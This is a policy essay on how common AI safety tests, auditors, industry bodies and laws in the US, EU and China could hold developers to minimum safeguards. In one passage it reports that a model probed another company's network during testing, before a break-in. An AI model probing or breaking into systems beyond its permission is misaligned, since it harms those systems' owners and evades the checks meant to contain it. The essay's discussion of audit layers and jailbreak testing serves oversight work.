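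One alternative is to standardise how organisations design tests instead of choosing one test for everybody. NIST proposed a framework of this kind in August, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The framework would suit a bank checking its own chatbot, but if every organisation builds its own test, nobody can compare results across developers.

The argument for waiting is much stronger for a ranking than for a minimum standard. To rank the best models, testers have to measure differences of a few percentage points, and grading errors can be larger than that. They can use much cruder tests to identify a model that has hardly any protection, as FAR.AI did with Grok 4.5.

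A minimum standard can also be easy to revise. It could fix the number of attempts, the filter settings and the human checks on graders, and require tests with harmless requests, while letting testers replace the questions every few months. An expiry date would force somebody to review the fixed rules. Developers might still do no more than the minimum, but those that now do the least would have to do more.

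A benchmark's pass mark has to allow for grading errors. If graders wrongly flag 2.3% of safe responses, a 2% limit on failures would reject a perfect model. A 10% limit would leave room for those errors and still catch a model that fails half the time. Testers could lower the limit as their graders improve.

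## Who could set common safety tests, and would developers be bound by them?

A minimum standard needs an organisation to write it and run it, and developers need a reason to fear failing it. During 2026, three American developers planned an organisation of their own and the White House collected voluntary promises from six companies. The European Union, California and China already had rules in force. These arrangements differ most in who learns the result and what a failure costs the developer:

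| Route | Who writes the test | Who runs it | Who sees the result | What happens if a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | A body set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Outside testers, and perhaps the body itself | Not settled | Not settled |
| White House Accord | Each company | The company, then an auditor it hires | The company's board | The board should see that the company fixes the problem |
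| US testing before release | The federal government | The federal government | The government and the developer | No published rule |
| EU AI Act | Mostly each developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Possible fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer | The developer | The public, in summary | No penalty for a bad result, but up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own published policy |
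| China's generative AI rules | Each company, to a state specification | The company or a tester it hires, with checks by officials | Officials | The company can't offer the service to the public |

### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to check the most advanced AI systems before developers release them. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that funding would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the organisation would need top researchers and a lot of computing power. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic.

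Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the three would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch their safety group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

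*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's article, lists the authority's planned tasks. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn developers' existing promises into specific practices, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some planners think the center has too few resources to keep up.

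The planned AI authority would be weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker can't avoid the rules by staying out. FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments. A developer, by contrast, could leave the AI authority or never join, and still sell its models. Stan notes that reports of the plan don't describe any enforcement powers.

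*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in July that the success of a FINRA-style regulator for AI would depend on its design. Removing the government's role changes that design substantially, partly because official supervision can protect a self-regulator from competition law. In 1963 the US Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit against the New York Stock Exchange to proceed. The exchange had told its members, without explanation, to cut their private wires to an outside dealer, and no agency had the power to review that order. In 1975 the court rejected a suit over the exchange's fixed commissions, largely because the SEC supervised them.

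An unsupervised AI authority that told its members to delay a release, or to stop doing business with a careless developer, would look more like the exchange in the 1963 case. Its lawyers might well advise it to publish tests and leave punishment to others. Published results would still help the hospital choose a supplier if the authority named the models and reported failures as well as passes.

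### Cartels and self-policing

Some of the industry opposes the authority. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against it. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also spoke out against new AI regulation, and 李 reports that their opposition stalled the plan for a joint public and private regulator. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

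Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to letting the dominant companies decide who writes the rules and whose interests those rules protect. The worry has a sound economic basis, because testing can cost a small company much the same as a large one. If getting a model approved cost $20 million, that would be about 0.04% of a year's revenue for a company with sales of $47 billion (Anthropic's annualised figure in June), but 20% for a start-up with sales of $100 million. The large company might support an approval requirement even if the requirement did nothing for safety.

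The planners could meet this objection by exempting smaller rivals. According to 李, the planners don't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, although a model that became capable enough could come under the rules later. But exemptions weaken the protection, because people refused by one model can turn to another. In July, FAR.AI found the weakest safeguards on Grok 4.5, whose maker is not one of the three planners.

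A threshold based on capability is probably the best compromise, since a weak model can do little harm even without guardrails. It would also help if the authority started with a crude test, like FAR.AI's check for common jailbreaks, and paid for it from its members' fees. A small developer with a capable model would then have to meet the same standard as Google without paying for the test. The authority would still have to give outsiders real votes to answer Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules.

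Other critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. The same three companies and Microsoft had earlier founded another safety group, the Frontier Model Forum. One person who had worked with it told The Information that businesses and politicians sometimes create a new organisation mainly to respond to public concern.

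The chemical industry's experience supports the critics. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. In its early years, the code had no outside checks or serious penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that companies in the programme were improving their environmental performance more slowly than those outside it.

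Nuclear power is a more encouraging case. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates their plants. The ratings are confidential, but operators' chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. A federal regulator can shut down a plant if its operator ignores a serious problem. The operators also knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

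AI developers also share an interest in preventing a disaster, but they have much less reason to police one another over fraud. An AI authority might therefore work fairly well for loss of control and biological weapons, but badly for everyday misuse. It would also lack an insurer and a federal regulator, which the nuclear institute has, unless somebody added them.

The best argument for the planned authority is that developers have the necessary expertise and no federal law is close to passing. A later regulator could also adopt the voluntary test. The choice of leaders will matter a good deal, and an adviser's power to publish a bad result over a member's objections would matter more than their fame. The planners have discussed Beth Barnes, the head of METR, as a possible scientific adviser, according to 李, though it isn't clear that they have approached everybody on their list.

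### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. First, internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and should keep it from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

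If a model starts probing another company's network during a test, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in, the first layer should detect the probing and stop it. If the alarm fails, the internal team should notice the fault, and if the team misses it or keeps quiet, the auditor may find it. The board committee can require managers to pay for a repair.

Extra checks help less if they share a weakness. If each of three checks independently missed a fault 20% of the time, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time. But an auditor who relies on the internal team's records will tend to miss whatever the team missed. If the auditor always did so, all three would miss the fault 4% of the time, the same as with two independent checks.

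The Accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding. He said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories already followed several of its practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The text allows for later laws, and Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". By contrast, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

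The Accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
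| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Each company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The January standards are internal, so six companies could each pass an audit against a different set of rules. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but they haven't yet chosen a common test.

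Buyers gain little from this arrangement, because the auditor reports to the board. The hospital would learn that its supplier had an auditor, but not what the auditor found. If all six companies hire an auditor, even that fact won't help the hospital choose between them.

The Accord also does little to change the incentive to race. In the earlier two-developer game, where each developer that goes fast creates a 30% risk of disaster, a developer gains 6 by going fast against a careful rival (56 instead of 50) and 10.5 by going fast against a fast one (24.5 instead of 14). An expected penalty above 10.5 would make caution the better choice in both cases. If an auditor caught only half of all violations, the penalty itself would have to exceed 21. A moral obligation with no penalty doesn't change the incentive unless executives care a good deal about keeping their word. In Gan's model, too,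 audits of this kind don't slow the race.

Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. A company that announced an audit and never held one could face the kind of deception claim that eight states have brought against OpenAI. If an auditor warned the board about a faulty control, the board did nothing and an accident followed, a victim's lawyers would want to show the jury that audit report. The Accord might therefore raise the expected cost of ignoring a known danger, but it could also tempt a company to hire an auditor who finds fewer dangers.

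The Accord has better coverage than the planned authority. Its signatories include Meta and xAI, which have the lowest grades among the large American developers in the Future of Life Institute's index. The Accord's main value may be that a later law adding a common test and penalties could build on the teams and auditors already in place.

### Government tests before release

A June 2026 executive order created a separate voluntary arrangement. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

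A month is long enough to run an existing set of questions many times, but it may be too short to discover a new kind of danger. One of GPT-4's testers said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Early access also lets a power company or a bank look for weaknesses in its own systems before criminals get the same model, which reduces the harm even if the developer changes nothing.

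The framework governing these tests is unpublished, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a model has to do to pass, or whether there is a pass mark. As with the classified benchmark of hacking ability, the results may inform officials but don't help buyers compare models.

The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then restored access on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice.

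A government that can keep a model off the market can give its developer a reason to prevent harm to strangers, because a delayed launch costs the developer revenue. Even a 30-day delay would take up a noticeable share of the time that a company's best model is ahead of its rivals. But a penalty only guides behaviour if the developer knows how to avoid it. If officials don't publish their criteria, a developer may spend more on pleasing them than on better filters. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the government sometimes wants fewer safeguards, so a company might reasonably fear that a secret test would serve purposes other than safety.

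Published criteria would solve part of this problem. The government could announce how many attack attempts it makes, which kinds of harm it tests for and what result leads to a delay, then publish a pass or a fail for each product. It could still keep the questions secret, as with AILuminate's hidden prompts.

The UK's AI Security Institute has more public standing as a tester, and it found weaknesses in Fable 5's filters before launch. But developers give it access by agreement, and a company can still release a model after the institute tells it that the safeguards are weak.

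### Disclosure laws in Europe and America

The EU's AI Act goes further than any American law. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to attack them deliberately to find weaknesses. But the law doesn't contain a common test, and the protocols it refers to are still developing.

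Under the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, a developer that signs the safety chapter writes its own framework, decides what level of risk it will accept, and chooses tests for four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It sends a report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. Outside evaluators should normally take part, but the developer can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

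Meta refused to sign the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Buyers get much less information than officials, because developers have to publish summaries of their reports only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk.

The AI Office can also run its own tests, demand changes and ultimately take a model off the European market. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. FAR.AI leads a group that is building weapons-related tests for the office, so Europe could end up with a common test even though the law initially relied on developers' own tests. If the office ran the same test on every large model and published the results, that would help buyers more than any measure now in force.

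California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't specify which tests they must run or what result is good enough. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

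These fines are small for the companies concerned. A company with yearly sales of $47 billion earns $1 million in about 11 minutes. The maximum European fine, at 3% of turnover, would be about $1.4 billion. If such a company could save $100 million by skipping a legally required safeguard, a $1 million fine could never deter it, but a $1.4 billion fine would if the chance of paying it were above about 7%.

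Another weakness of the Californian approach is that the state can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less and in vaguer terms. Anthropic dropped its guarantee to stop because of competition rather than the law, but the threat of fines adds to that pressure. Under a common minimum, a company couldn't lower the standard by rewriting its own policy.

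The laws make it harder for large developers to justify saying nothing, because each has to report something on every new model. But each can still choose the measure that makes it look best, so the reports would be far more useful if the laws also required one shared test.

The federal government may try to overturn these state laws. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflict with national policy, challenge them in court and attach conditions to some federal funding. A single national standard could make compliance simpler, but striking down the state laws without replacing them would leave American buyers to rely on the Accord's private audits.

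### China's pass marks

China has something closer to a common test. Officials issued security requirements for generative AI in 2024 and turned them into a national standard the next year. Under these requirements, a company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and test its model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

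The third requirement is sensible, and most Western safety tests lack one like it. A model that refused everything would pass the second requirement but fail the third. Officials also run their own checks, and a company can't offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until it completes the registration. Failure therefore delays revenue, which gives the company a strong reason to pass.

The test's content shows why it matters who writes it. The list of risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", so much of the effort goes into political censorship. A 90% pass mark is also far too low for the gravest dangers, since it would allow 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. Each company writes its own questions, so two models with the same score may have taken tests of different difficulty. Officials publish the names of registered services but not their scores, so buyers can see which models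 passed but can't rank them.

A democratic government could copy the structure without the censorship. It could set separate limits for severe and minor harms, keep the requirement on over-refusal, and have an independent body write the test questions. International agreement on such a test seems unlikely soon, although 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of the most advanced AI in September 2026.

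### Who should choose the auditor?

Under the Accord, each company picks and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Similarly, Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings to some bonds once it began charging the companies that issued them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has proposed accrediting AI auditors and assigning them neutrally, so that developers couldn't choose their own.

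Accreditation can keep out auditors who lack the skills or have a financial interest in the company. But it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient accredited auditor, which assigning auditors would prevent. The two AI graders in *MUSE*, for example, rated 12.1% and 4.7% of the same set of responses as harmful. With a limit of 10%, an auditor using the first grader would fail the model and one using the second would pass it. A developer free to choose would hire the second auditor, whereas a random draw between the two would fail the model half the time.

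An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for neutral assignment. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Under the old system, auditors had often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories reduced their pollution.

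The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Chimney smoke is also far easier to measure than resistance to jailbreaks. Still, the factories polluted less when honest reports reached a regulator who could punish them, which suggests that changing who picks and pays the auditor can change companies' behaviour as well as the auditor's reports.

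AI has fewer qualified auditors than Gujarat had, and many have worked for the companies they would assess. FAR.AI has helped developers with their safeguards, and Gray Swan's co-founder sits on OpenAI's board. Banning auditors with any such ties might leave nobody competent. A more practical rule would bar an auditor from assessing any company that had paid it for other work in, say, the previous two years, but let it assess others. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, which would also keep audit fees from falling mainly on small companies.

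The Standards Authority plans to certify auditors, but its founders would be among the companies those auditors judge. It would be better placed to accredit them if people from outside the industry controlled the decision. A government agency such as NIST could also accredit auditors and check a sample of their audits by repeating the tests, as the inspectors did in Gujarat. Accredited auditors would still need a test that measures the right thing and allows for grading errors.

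### Making failure expensive

Published test results would help a hospital avoid a model that leaks patient records, but they would do much less to protect people who have no connection to the buyer. A bank might read that a model helps fraudsters and buy it anyway, because the model is cheap and the victims aren't the bank's customers.

A test can make developers bear those costs only if a bad result has consequences they want to avoid. The simplest rule would bar a company from selling a model until it passes. Regulators already do this with new medicines and aircraft. This rule doesn't depend on finding the victims after an accident, or on the company having enough money to compensate them. But it also does the most harm when the test is wrong, since a useful model may stay off the market for months. And it wouldn't cover a dangerous model that the company uses only internally.

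Courts could use a common standard too. In negligence cases, judges often look to industry standards to decide how much care the law requires, but AI has no agreed standard yet. If the industry wrote one and courts treated compliance as sufficient care, developers would in effect decide when they are liable.

The accident model from earlier shows how much depends on the level. An accident there does $1,000 billion of harm, and the best amount of safety spending is $9 billion. Suppose the industry sets a standard that costs only $4 billion to meet, and meeting it frees a company from all liability:

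| What the company could lose in court ($bn) | Safety spending if it is liable for every accident ($bn) | Safety spending with the $4 billion standard ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 160 | 3 | 4 |
| 640 | 7 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 |

The company with $40 billion ignores the weak standard because it has too little to lose. The company with $160 billion becomes slightly more careful, because compliance costs it less than the risk of a lawsuit. But the standard lets the richest companies cut their spending by up to $5 billion, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 2% for the company that could pay for all the harm. Today's largest developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, so an industry standard that protected them from liability could make some of them less careful than liability alone would.

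Courts can treat an industry safety standard as a minimum rather than a full defence. A developer that failed the test would be presumed careless, while one that passed would still have to show that it had dealt with dangers the test didn't cover. This rule would be harder on developers and less predictable, but it would let the industry contribute its expertise without deciding its own liability. Insurers could use the same test results to set premiums, so a developer with weak safeguards would pay more before anybody was hurt.
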